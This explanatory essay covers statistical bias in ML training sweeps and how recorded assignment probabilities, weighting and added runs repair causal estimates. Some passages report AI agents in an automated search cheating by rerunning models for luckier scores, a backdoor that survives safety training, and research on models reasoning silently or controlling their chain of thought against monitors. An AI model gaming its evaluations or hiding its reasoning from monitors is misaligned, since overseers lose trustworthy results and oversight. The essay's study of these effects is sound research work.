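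Adding seeds is usually good practice, but it biases the estimate if the decision to add them depends on the first result. Suppose safety data has no effect, and a team knows that 50% of answers are harmful without it. If the first run with the data ends below 50%, the team stops. If it ends above 50%, the team trains two more seeds and averages all three. With a standard deviation of 10 points between seeds, the estimated effect averages −8.0 points when the team stops and +2.7 when it adds seeds. The overall average is −2.7 points, even though the team reports every run.

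Significance tests have the same problem. A team that tests its result after each of five equal batches of runs, and stops at the first result significant at the 5% level, will find an effect 14% of the time when there is none.

Preregistration helps because it fixes such rules before the results are in. Canale preregistered both the pilot and an earlier analysis of public data on Pythia classifiers. In that earlier analysis, the compute needed to push the attack success rate below 10% grew as $N^{0.60}$. But preregistering an analysis can't change how someone else trained the models. The training recipe for the Pythia classifiers varied with size, so the exponent may partly reflect the recipes. The Qwen pilot used one recipe at every size, which makes its comparison between sizes much cleaner.

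### Runs that go missing

Some runs never reach the results table because training crashed or the model was obviously broken. Leaving them out is harmless if the failures are unrelated to the intervention and the outcome. But in the example with 10 points of seed noise, if a team trains five treated runs and discards the worst one as a failure, the average of the other four will be 2.9 points too good.

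Dropping runs because of their outcome can also hide part of a real effect. Suppose safety data lowers the harmful-answer rate by 10 points, and so does a second fix. One run of each combination gives rates of 50% with neither, 40% with either one alone and 30% with both. If the team drops every run above 45%, it loses the run with neither. The two runs with safety data average 35% and the one remaining run without it is at 40%, so the estimated effect of safety data is −5 points instead of −10.

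If the team recorded the second fix and includes it as a control, the coefficient returns to −10. So the bias depends on whether the regression includes the other reasons runs passed the cut-off. With seed noise, no control can fully remove the bias, because some runs passed partly by luck.

Some methods reduce bad behaviour by making a model less capable. To filter these out, Chen and colleagues disqualified a method if the model's score on any of three capability tests fell clearly below the untrained model's score. They counted human ideas that failed this check as zero instead of leaving them out, and a chart shows the safety scores of those ideas separately. This is a good solution because readers can see what the filter removed.

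The check can still miss large losses. With 200 or 300 questions per test, a method passes unless its score falls by more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores on the instruction-following test fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Each drop was within its margin of error, but if the methods did not really harm performance, some scores should have risen. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check only rules out a collapse in scores.

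One of the risks in Canale's pilot was a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. Safety training without knowledge of the trigger failed to remove it at four of the five model sizes tested. The burden at those sizes is known only to exceed the training the models received. Dropping them would leave one size, which is not enough to estimate a slope. Canale leaves the exponent undetermined.

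### Searches guided by earlier results

When earlier results decide what to run next, an intervention that scores badly by chance may never be rerun. Suppose a team tries two equally good interventions once each, drops the one that scores lower and runs the other three more times. With a seed standard deviation of 10 points, the dropped intervention looks on average 5.6 points worse than it is, because its estimate rests on one unlucky run. The other looks only 1.4 points better than it is, because its lucky first result is averaged with three new runs. The expected gap between them is 7 points, even though the team has reported all five runs.

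Chen and colleagues ran a large guided search. For each kind of bad behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours or until progress stalled. An agent read the results so far, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and shared the score with the others. The searches produced 1,601 methods that could be used in a regression, but the agents did not choose them at random.

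In a study by Chen and colleagues, a Claude model rated the complexity of each method from 1 to 100, and more complex methods tended to perform better. But agents also added complexity as a search went on, while they were learning from earlier attempts. Among methods from the same stage of a search, the correlation was weaker or reversed. A regression that doesn't control for stage would therefore attribute improvements from experience to complexity.

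Controlling for stage can't fix every comparison. Agents looking for ways to stop models from concealing uncertainty switched from supervised fine-tuning to preference optimization once the latter performed better. If a switch is complete, every early method uses one technique and every late method uses the other, so the regression can't separate the effect of technique from that of stage.

Agents also converged on the same ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. In a search with 150 methods, only about three would be left as a comparison group. Those three would have half of the total absolute weight in a regression without controls, and they would probably be unusual in other ways too.

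Because the search is so far from random, the evidence for the winning methods comes from later tests. Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark from the agents for each kind of bad behaviour. In all ten cases, the method that scored highest on the visible benchmarks beat the untrained model on the hidden one.

They then used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so its scores for the chosen methods are no longer unbiased. For the final test they used Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents scenarios and talks to the model. The chosen methods beat the untrained model for almost every behaviour and conversation length.

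Testing the same trained model on new questions removes luck that came from the old questions, but not luck that came from the seed. Chen and colleagues also applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, which required new training runs. The gains persisted, so a lucky seed is an unlikely explanation.

The hidden benchmarks differ in how independent they are of the benchmarks the agents optimized. For prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in its data, the hidden benchmark tests the model in a new setting where it uses tools. For power seeking, the hidden benchmark consists of unseen games from a benchmark the agents were already optimizing, so a method that exploited a flaw in that benchmark's scoring could do well on the new games too.

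Some agents deliberately tried to benefit from luck. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had run the same model again, hoping for a better score. One agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one cheating attempt reached the top three for its behaviour, and none became a reported method.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. It tried over 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The 65% is probably somewhat too high, because the agent optimized its Petri score directly and Petri was therefore not an independent test. The released model's 72% did not come from picking the best of these attempts.

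A controlled experiment can still include searches if it treats each whole search as one unit. Chen and colleagues started 30 searches from a human idea and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, using the same behaviours and models. The two groups performed similarly. Within each search, the methods depend on earlier scores, but this happens in both groups, so it doesn't bias the comparison.

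### Models trained for other purposes

Comparing released models is cheaper than running a sweep because someone else has already paid for the training. The main danger is an *omitted variable*, which affects the outcome and is related to the intervention but is missing from the regression. Suppose a researcher compares released models with and without a data filter. Of the filtered models, 80% also had extra safety training, compared with 30% of the others, and the safety training lowers the harmful-answer rate by 20 points. If the regression leaves out safety training, the filter's coefficient will include (0.8 − 0.3) × (−20) = −10 points caused by the safety training.

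We can write this with the outcome weights. If $U_i$ is the omitted variable and $\gamma_U$ is its effect, the bias is

$$\gamma_U \sum_i w_i U_i$$

The sum is the weighted difference in $U$ between treated and untreated models. It is zero by construction for a variable the regression includes, but not necessarily for one it leaves out. A researcher who can find out $U$ for each model can calculate the sum and see how serious the problem might be.

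*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* applies this approach to a large set of 92 pretrained models, with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. Adding details of architecture and data to the number of parameters and training tokens improved its predictions of benchmark scores by 3% to 28%. Training data with 15% to 25% code seemed to be a good compromise between language and programming tasks, and models trained on more web text tended to be less truthful.

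These comparisons are correlational. The paper examines which decisions are "associated with" better performance, and contrasts its method with experiments that change one aspect of training and keep the rest fixed, which it describes as rigorous but expensive. Its introduction also refers to the "impact" of design choices, but an association alone can't establish a causal effect.

The result for web text is hard to interpret because a developer who relies mostly on web text may also have less money, an older recipe or weaker filters, any of which could make a model less truthful. The finding on code is easier to believe because, according to the paper, controlled studies have separately found that training on code improves some kinds of reasoning.

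The sample also contains fewer independent decisions than models, because developers often train several sizes on the same data. Those models contribute several outcomes but only one choice of data mix. The sample excludes models that developers never released or didn't document well enough. If developers tend to release only models that perform well, design choices that help can look less useful than they are, as in the example where the plain baseline was missing.

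Many developers don't disclose their models' training data. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* therefore had each model generate 5,000 to 10,000 texts without a prompt, and used another model to classify them as web text, code and so on. For models with known data, the estimated share of web text correlated at 0.92 with the true share. That is accurate enough for prediction, but it raises a new problem for causal questions, because a model's output depends on all of its training, including choices unrelated to the data mix.

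### Chain-of-thought monitoring

Some important claims about safety training compare models that differ in many ways at once. Developers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) examines how stages of training at OpenAI affect a model's ability to solve problems without writing any reasoning and its ability to control what its written reasoning looks like. Both abilities could make this monitoring harder.

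They report that base models that predict text better (those with lower *perplexity*) are also better at reasoning silently, as are models with certain changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. They call both abilities imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor, but expect monitoring to become harder as models improve.

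The evidence on perplexity is correlational because perplexity is a result of training, not a setting. A team can lower it with a bigger model, more data, or data that more closely resembles the test text. More layers let a model do more computation before it outputs a word, which could plausibly improve its silent reasoning. Training on text that resembles the test text might lower perplexity just as much without improving silent reasoning.

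The LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) moves from a correlation to a causal claim. It collects evidence that perplexity and silent reasoning are "strongly correlated", then states that improving perplexity "reliably increases" a model's ability to work without writing out its reasoning. The correlation is enough for a forecast as long as developers keep improving perplexity in the same ways as before, but it doesn't show whether one particular way of lowering perplexity will make a model harder to monitor.

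Architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data are settings, so a developer can test each in otherwise identical runs. Comparisons between finished models are weaker evidence about these settings because newer models usually combine a new architecture with more reinforcement learning and different data.

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models' control over their chain of thought increases somewhat with model size but falls quickly with more post-training, the training that follows pretraining. By November, Pachocki and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning, usually part of post-training, can increase this control. These findings seem to conflict, but both can be true because post-training includes other stages and the effect of reinforcement learning may depend on what it rewards. A developer could test this by further training several copies of one checkpoint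 with different amounts and kinds of reinforcement learning, keeping everything else the same.

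## Can the record of how runs were chosen repair the estimate?

The record can repair an estimate if chance helped decide which runs got the intervention and the record shows the probabilities. Economists rarely have such a record. One study of rural India compares households whose first well failed with households whose first well didn't, but nobody knows how likely each well was to fail. A team that runs a sweep usually has the launch script and a log of every launch. If the script gave safety data to small models with a probability of 50%, an analyst can compare that number with the probability that the regression implies.

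### The probabilities a regression implies

In *Potential weights and implicit causal designs in linear regression*, the economist Jiafeng Chen works out which treatment probabilities would make a coefficient a causal comparison whatever the outcomes are. Chen calls these probabilities the *implicit design*.

For one yes/no intervention, the derivation takes a few lines. Suppose run $i$ would end $c$ points higher both with and without the safety data. The effect in that run is the same as before, so the expected coefficient should be the same too. Write $S$ for the sum of the squared residuals. The run's outcome weight is $(1-\hat D_i)/S$ if it gets the data and $-\hat D_i/S$ if it doesn't. With a treatment probability of $\pi_i$, the expected coefficient changes by

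$$c\left[\pi_i\,\frac{1-\hat D_i}{S} - (1-\pi_i)\,\frac{\hat D_i}{S}\right] = \frac{c\,(\pi_i - \hat D_i)}{S}$$

This is zero for every $c$ only if $\pi_i = \hat D_i$, so the implicit design is the predicted treatment, which the analyst has already calculated to find the weights.

In the 14-run sweep with a dummy for each size, the implied probabilities are 0.5 for small models, 0.25 for large ones and 1 for very large ones. A script would produce exactly these probabilities if it randomly picked four of the eight small runs and one of the four large runs to treat, and always treated both very large runs. In the four-run sweep with the wrong sign, the implied probabilities are 0.25, 0.75, 0.75 and 1.25. No probability can be 1.25, so no assignment rule could justify that regression. Justifying it would require an assumption about outcomes, such as equal effects in all runs.

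The derivation treats $\hat D_i$ and $S$ as fixed. This is exact for the 14-run script above, because every draw gives the same predictions, and nearly exact for large sweeps. With four independent coin tosses, the predictions vary a lot between draws, and a value above 1 can arise by chance.

Implied probabilities between 0 and 1 can still be wrong. If the team enters model size as a number in the 14-run sweep, the implied probabilities are 0.42, 0.56 and 0.69, which don't match those in the script. Researchers can check a sweep's implied probabilities against its script, but with social data they can only argue about whether the implied probabilities are right.

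The same check works for regressions with run and checkpoint dummies. Their implicit design gives every run the same set of probabilities over starting times, so a team's record fails the check if the team always adds the data later in large models. Jiafeng Chen also shows that adding controls that change over time usually leaves no valid design.

### How much a wrong design matters

Economists seldom state the assignment probabilities or the average effect behind their regressions. Jiafeng Chen had AI agents read 1,051 papers published in two leading journals between January 2020 and June 2026. Of the 98 that assumed an intervention was as good as random given the controls, nine named the effect they were estimating.

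Chen then re-analysed nine published studies, and all of them failed the exact test. Each study had some observations with implied probabilities outside the range from 0 to 1, and the share of such observations ranged from 0.2% to 39.5% across studies. Every study also failed a test of whether the treatment probability was linear in the controls.

An approximate test shows whether the failure matters. It compares the coefficient with an estimator called *augmented inverse-probability weighting* (AIPW), which combines the regression's predicted outcomes with an explicit set of probabilities $\tilde\pi_i$. AIPW gives the right answer in large samples if either the predictions or the probabilities are correct. The gap between the two estimates is

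$$\text{AIPW} - \beta = -\frac{\sum_i (\tilde\pi_i - \hat D_i)\,e_i}{\sum_i \tilde\pi_i(1-\tilde\pi_i)}$$

where $e_i$ is the regression's error for run $i$. The gap is large only if the regression's mistakes about treatment line up with its mistakes about outcomes.

The 14-run sweep with size as a number is a bad case:

| Size | Runs | True probability | Implied probability | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
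| Small | 8 | 0.5 | 0.42 | −1.1 |
| Large | 4 | 0.25 | 0.56 | +4.4 |
| Very large | 2 | 1 | 0.69 | −4.4 |

Where the implied probability is too high, outcomes are above the fitted line, and where it is too low, they are below. The formula gives a gap of +3.2 points, which takes the coefficient from −11.6 back to −8.4, the result with size dummies. (The theorem assumes probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, but the arithmetic works here because the very large runs have no weight in the AIPW estimate.)

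In the published studies, the two kinds of mistake were mostly unrelated. Jiafeng Chen tried 50 combinations of regression and probabilities, and only three moved the estimate by more than one standard error. The one clear exception was a study of the film *The Birth of a Nation* and racial hate, where some alternative probabilities changed the estimate by about half.

This is less reassuring for sweeps. The correlation between the two kinds of mistake was less than 10% of its largest possible value in 47 of the 50 combinations, but it is 73% in the 14-run example. That example is made up, but with only three model sizes, mistakes have little chance to cancel out.

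### Using the recorded probabilities

The easiest repair is to add the recorded probability to the regression as a control. In the earlier example, where the treatment probability was 10% for small, short runs and 90% for all others, additive controls gave an estimate of −6.5 points instead of the true average of −15. If the recorded probability replaces those controls, the predicted treatment in a large sweep matches the true probability of 0.1 or 0.9. Since 0.1 × 0.9 equals 0.9 × 0.1, every run has the same ex-ante weight, and the coefficient tends towards −15.

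Sometimes the script doesn't contain the probabilities explicitly. Suppose adding safety data takes one extra unit of compute in a small run and three in a large run, and the team has four extra units available. The script goes through three small runs and one large run in random order and adds the data whenever enough of the four units remain. The large run gets the data if it comes first or second, so its probability is 1/2. Listing all the orders gives 2/3 for each small run.

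For a bigger sweep, the analyst can rerun the script thousands of times and record how often each run gets the data. Borusyak and Hull (2020), in *Non-Random Exposure to Exogenous Shocks*, recommend simulating the assignment this way, then either subtracting the average simulated treatment from the actual one or controlling for it. They apply the method to high-speed rail in China, where a simple regression suggested that better rail connections greatly increased employment. To simulate alternative networks, they swapped lines that had opened with similar ones that were planned but not built. The effect disappeared after they adjusted for each region's expected connections. The method relies on an assumption that *What's the Magic Formula Instrument?* (2026) calls "Known Assignment Process". This assumption can hold exactly in a sweep because a script assigns the data, whereas the rail study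 had to judge which lines could have opened.

The same simulations provide a significance test that works in small sweeps. If the safety data has no effect on any run, each run would have had the same outcome under any other assignment. In the 14-run sweep, there are 70 ways to choose four of eight small runs and four ways to choose one of four large runs, or 280 assignments. Only the actual assignment gives a coefficient as far from zero as −8.4, so the p-value is 1/280, or about 0.4%. If a team picks one of four runs at random to leave untreated, there are only four assignments, and the p-value can't be below 25%.

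*Inverse-probability weighting* uses the probabilities without a regression. Each run counts in inverse proportion to the probability of the treatment status it ended up with:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\left[\frac{D_i\,y_i}{\pi_i} - \frac{(1-D_i)\,y_i}{1-\pi_i}\right]$$

In the 14-run sweep, each small run counts twice, the treated large run counts four times, and each untreated large run counts 4/3 times. Over the 12 small and large runs, the estimate is 14 − 23.3 = −9.3, which is the plain average effect for those sizes. The estimate must exclude the very large runs because they had no chance of being untreated.

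The drawback is that improbable runs can dominate the estimate. A treated run that had a 5% chance of being treated counts 20 times. Hazlett and Shinkre point out that regression weights can't grow this way because they don't divide by a probability.

### When earlier results change the odds

A search that favours whatever has worked so far changes its probabilities of choosing each intervention from run to run. Suppose two equally good interventions both produce 50% harmful answers on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points between seeds. The team trains one run with each, then gives a third run to the better-looking intervention with 90% probability. As in the guided searches described earlier, an unlucky first result usually goes uncorrected, so simple averages make each intervention look 1.1 points worse than it is.

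Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, show the same bias in a larger two-stage trial and correct it with recorded probabilities. At each step, an intervention gets a score:

$$\text{score} = m + \frac{\mathbb{1}\{\text{chosen}\}\,(y - m)}{e}$$

Here $m$ is a prediction from earlier results and $e$ is the probability of choosing that intervention at that step. Suppose the worse-looking intervention had 56% harmful answers in its first run, so $m$ is 56, and it has a 10% chance of getting the third run. If the search passes it over, the score is 56. If it gets the run and the run ends at 50%, the score is 56 + (50 − 56)/0.1 = −4. The average score is 0.9 × 56 + 0.1 × (−4) = 50, which is correct, although the second score is off by 54 points.

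Scores this erratic make ordinary confidence intervals unreliable. Hadad and colleagues therefore give less weight to steps at which an intervention was unlikely to be chosen, and prove that the resulting estimate is approximately normal in large samples. The proof requires the search to keep trying every intervention often enough, and their introductory example has a million observations. For a sweep of only 30 runs, randomization tests look more suitable. *Randomization Tests for Adaptively Collected Data* (2023) extends them to adaptive experiments by resampling the assignments.

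Most of this theory also assumes that the units are independent draws from one population, which poorly describes a sweep that moves to larger models as it goes on. *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (2026) develops an alternative based on the assignment itself.

Researchers have also tested these methods more thoroughly for detecting effects than for estimating them. Song, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical inference under response-adaptive experimental designs*, reviewed 36 health and biostatistics studies. They found that 26 of the 32 studies where statistical power was relevant measured it, but only eight of the 35 where bias was relevant measured bias.

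A team that hasn't started its search can choose a rule that is easier to analyse. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes one such rule, *exploration sampling*, which Kasy and Sautmann proposed. Each intervention's share of the next batch is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the current probability that it is the best one. With probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, the shares are 48%, 38% and 14%. The leader never gets more than half the runs, so the team keeps collecting evidence on the others.

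When an AI agent chooses the experiments, the estimate is harder to repair because the probability of each choice is unknown. An extension of the method by Hadad and colleagues lets the probabilities depend on each unit's characteristics, but according to the survey, it doesn't cover an unknown black-box rule. A team could estimate the probabilities by saving everything the agent had read before each decision, asking the same model to decide 100 times, and counting how often it chooses each intervention. Someone would have to judge which differently worded proposals count as the same intervention.

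### When a rule leaves nothing to chance

A perfect record is little help if the rule was deterministic. Suppose a script adds safety data to every model with more than a billion parameters. The probability of getting the data is 0 up to that size and 1 above it. The runs therefore lack what statisticians call *overlap*, which requires that each kind of run could have been trained with or without the data. Inverse-probability weighting can't fix this, because there are no large runs without safety data to weight. If the regression controls for the recorded probability, that variable equals the treatment variable in every run, so the treatment's coefficient is undefined.

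Some information may remain at the cutoff. Narita and Yata (2021), in *Algorithm is Experiment*, average a known rule's treatment probability over a small neighbourhood of each unit and let the neighbourhood shrink. They prove that the data can identify an effect only where this average stays strictly between 0 and 1, which for a deterministic rule happens only at the boundary.

They applied their method to a US rule for giving COVID-19 relief money to hospitals. A simple regression suggested that each extra million dollars led to 5.58 more COVID-19 patients in a hospital. When they compared hospitals close to the eligibility boundary, the increase disappeared.

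If a script adds safety data whenever an early checkpoint gives more than 40% harmful answers, runs at 39% and 41% are reasonably comparable. Estimating the data's effect this way would take many runs near the cutoff, and a sweep of 14 runs may have only one or two such pairs. Those pairs are also little help in estimating the effect on a run that started at 70%. A cutoff based on model size is worse because developers train only a few sizes, so there may be no models near it.

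Choosing some runs at random avoids the problem. Suppose a team with four configurations would normally add the data to the best one so far. If it instead picks one of the four at random a fifth of the time, it chooses the best configuration with probability 85% and each of the others with probability 5%. This changes the search only slightly, and every configuration can contribute to the estimate.

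### Interacted regression and balancing weights

Without recorded probabilities, an analyst can still replace the plain regression with one that lets effects vary. Hazlett and Shinkre recommend methods that assume outcomes with and without treatment are each linear in the controls, with separate slopes. One method fits one regression to the treated runs and another to the untreated runs, uses them to predict both outcomes for every run, and averages the differences. This gives exactly the same estimate as an interacted regression.

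*Balancing weights* are the most even weights that make the treated and untreated groups each match the whole sample's average for every control. The estimate is then the difference between the two groups' weighted means.

Hazlett and Shinkre tested these methods on simulated data with seven equal groups and 1,000 observations. The effects ranged from −9 to +9 and averaged zero. In the three groups with negative effects, 10% of units were treated, compared with 50% in the others. The plain regression's estimates averaged +2.0. Interacted regression and balancing weights were almost exactly right on average. Their standard errors were 5% to 6% larger than the plain regression's, and their typical total error was nearly half as large.

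That drawback would be greater in a small sweep. With 14 runs and five controls, an interacted regression has 12 coefficients, which leaves only two degrees of freedom for estimating the noise. Hazlett and Shinkre accept that plain regression may be preferable when there are many controls relative to the amount of data, or little reason to expect the effects to differ.

Researchers also disagree about how robust an interacted regression is. Jiafeng Chen shows that with numerical controls, it generally needs stricter conditions on the assignment probabilities than a plain regression. Hazlett and Shinkre instead justify the interacted regression with an assumption about outcomes. The disagreement disappears if each kind of run has its own dummy, which is a good reason to use dummies when there are enough runs.

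These methods can also hide the fact that runs are missing. In the 14-run sweep, an interacted regression with size coded as a number gives an estimate of −12.7 points. The sweep has no untreated very large models, so the regression extends a straight line from the untreated small and large models, at 20% and 30%, and predicts 40% for them. This implies an effect of −34 points at that size.

Balancing weights have the same weakness. To match the sweep's average size, they put 43% of the untreated weight on small runs and 57% on large ones. Every untreated weight is positive, and the output doesn't show that the untreated group has no very large runs. Requiring balance on each size separately would reveal the problem, because no weights could meet that requirement.

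### Choosing the next run

The best repair is often one more run. Variance weighting makes it easy to calculate what each possible 15th run would do to the regression with size dummies:

| 15th run | Small models' share of effect weight | Large | Very large | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.7% | 27.3% | 0% | 0.60σ |
| Small, untreated | 74.8% | 25.2% | 0% | 0.58σ |
| Large, untreated | 71.4% | 28.6% | 0% | 0.60σ |
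| Large, treated | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% | 0.56σ |
| Very large, treated | 72.7% | 27.3% | 0% | 0.60σ |
| Very large, untreated | 58.5% | 22.0% | 19.5% | 0.54σ |

Adding an untreated very large run raises that size's share of the effect weight from 0 to 19.5% and gives the smallest standard error, because it also lets the two existing treated runs of that size contribute to the estimate. A third treated run of that size would take a similar amount of compute and change nothing. If the team doesn't have enough compute for another very large run, a treated large run is the next best choice for precision.

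The new run could change the conclusion considerably, since the coefficient would be −7.5 if the run ended at 10% harmful answers and −13.4 if it ended at 40%. But one untreated run is weak evidence about very large models alone, because the gap at that size has a standard error of 1.22σ, or about 5 points if seeds vary by 4 points and 23 points if they vary by 18.5.

Choosing the run from this table avoids the bias that comes from adding seeds after a disappointing result, because the table contains no outcomes. The team should still decide to add the run before it sees the coefficient. It should also use the same code, data and hardware as before, because otherwise the treated and untreated runs could differ for reasons unrelated to the safety data.

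### From run table to report

An analyst can do most of the work before looking at any outcomes:

```
INPUT: one row per launched run, including failed and unreported runs
       configuration, seed, parent checkpoint, launch time
       D = 1 if treated, 0 if not
       p = recorded probability of treatment, if known
       y = outcome (hidden until step 6)

1. Choose controls X from settings fixed before training.

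2. D_hat = least-squares prediction of D from X
   d     = D - D_hat
   w     = d / sum(d^2)

3. For each kind of run:
       effect weight = sum of w over treated runs
       compare D_hat with p

4. If D_hat is below 0 or above 1:
       change the controls or add a run
   If D_hat differs clearly from p:
       control for p, or weight by inverse probability
   If p is 0 or 1 for some kind of run:
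       add the missing run, or limit the claim to other kinds

5. Write down the estimator, the average effect it targets
   and any further runs. Train those runs.

6. Reveal y and calculate the estimate.
   Refit without each run in turn.
   Redraw D many times with the launch script, recalculating
   the estimate each time, to get a p-value.

7. Report the estimate, the assignment rule, the effect weights
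   by kind of run, the most influential run, and every run
   that has no outcome, with the reason.
```

Including every launched run in the table also corrects for some of the selection described earlier. If the log lists five seeds and the paper reports only the best one, the analyst can add the other four, provided the team saved their results.

The free R package *lmw* (Chattopadhyay, Greifer and Zubizarreta, 2023) calculates the weights for both plain and interacted regressions, and shows how closely the weighted groups match each other and the target population. It gives untreated runs positive weights and then subtracts their weighted average, so most of those runs' weights have the opposite sign from the ones here. The analyst still has to compare the predictions with the launch script, and to add up the weights by run if the table has one row per checkpoint.

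For the original 14-run sweep, a short report could read: "Safety data lowered the harmful-answer rate by a weighted average of 8.4 points, with 73% of the weight on small models and 27% on large ones. The script chose the treated runs at random within those two sizes. Without the one treated large run, the estimate is 4 points. We trained no very large model without the data, so we have no estimate for that size."
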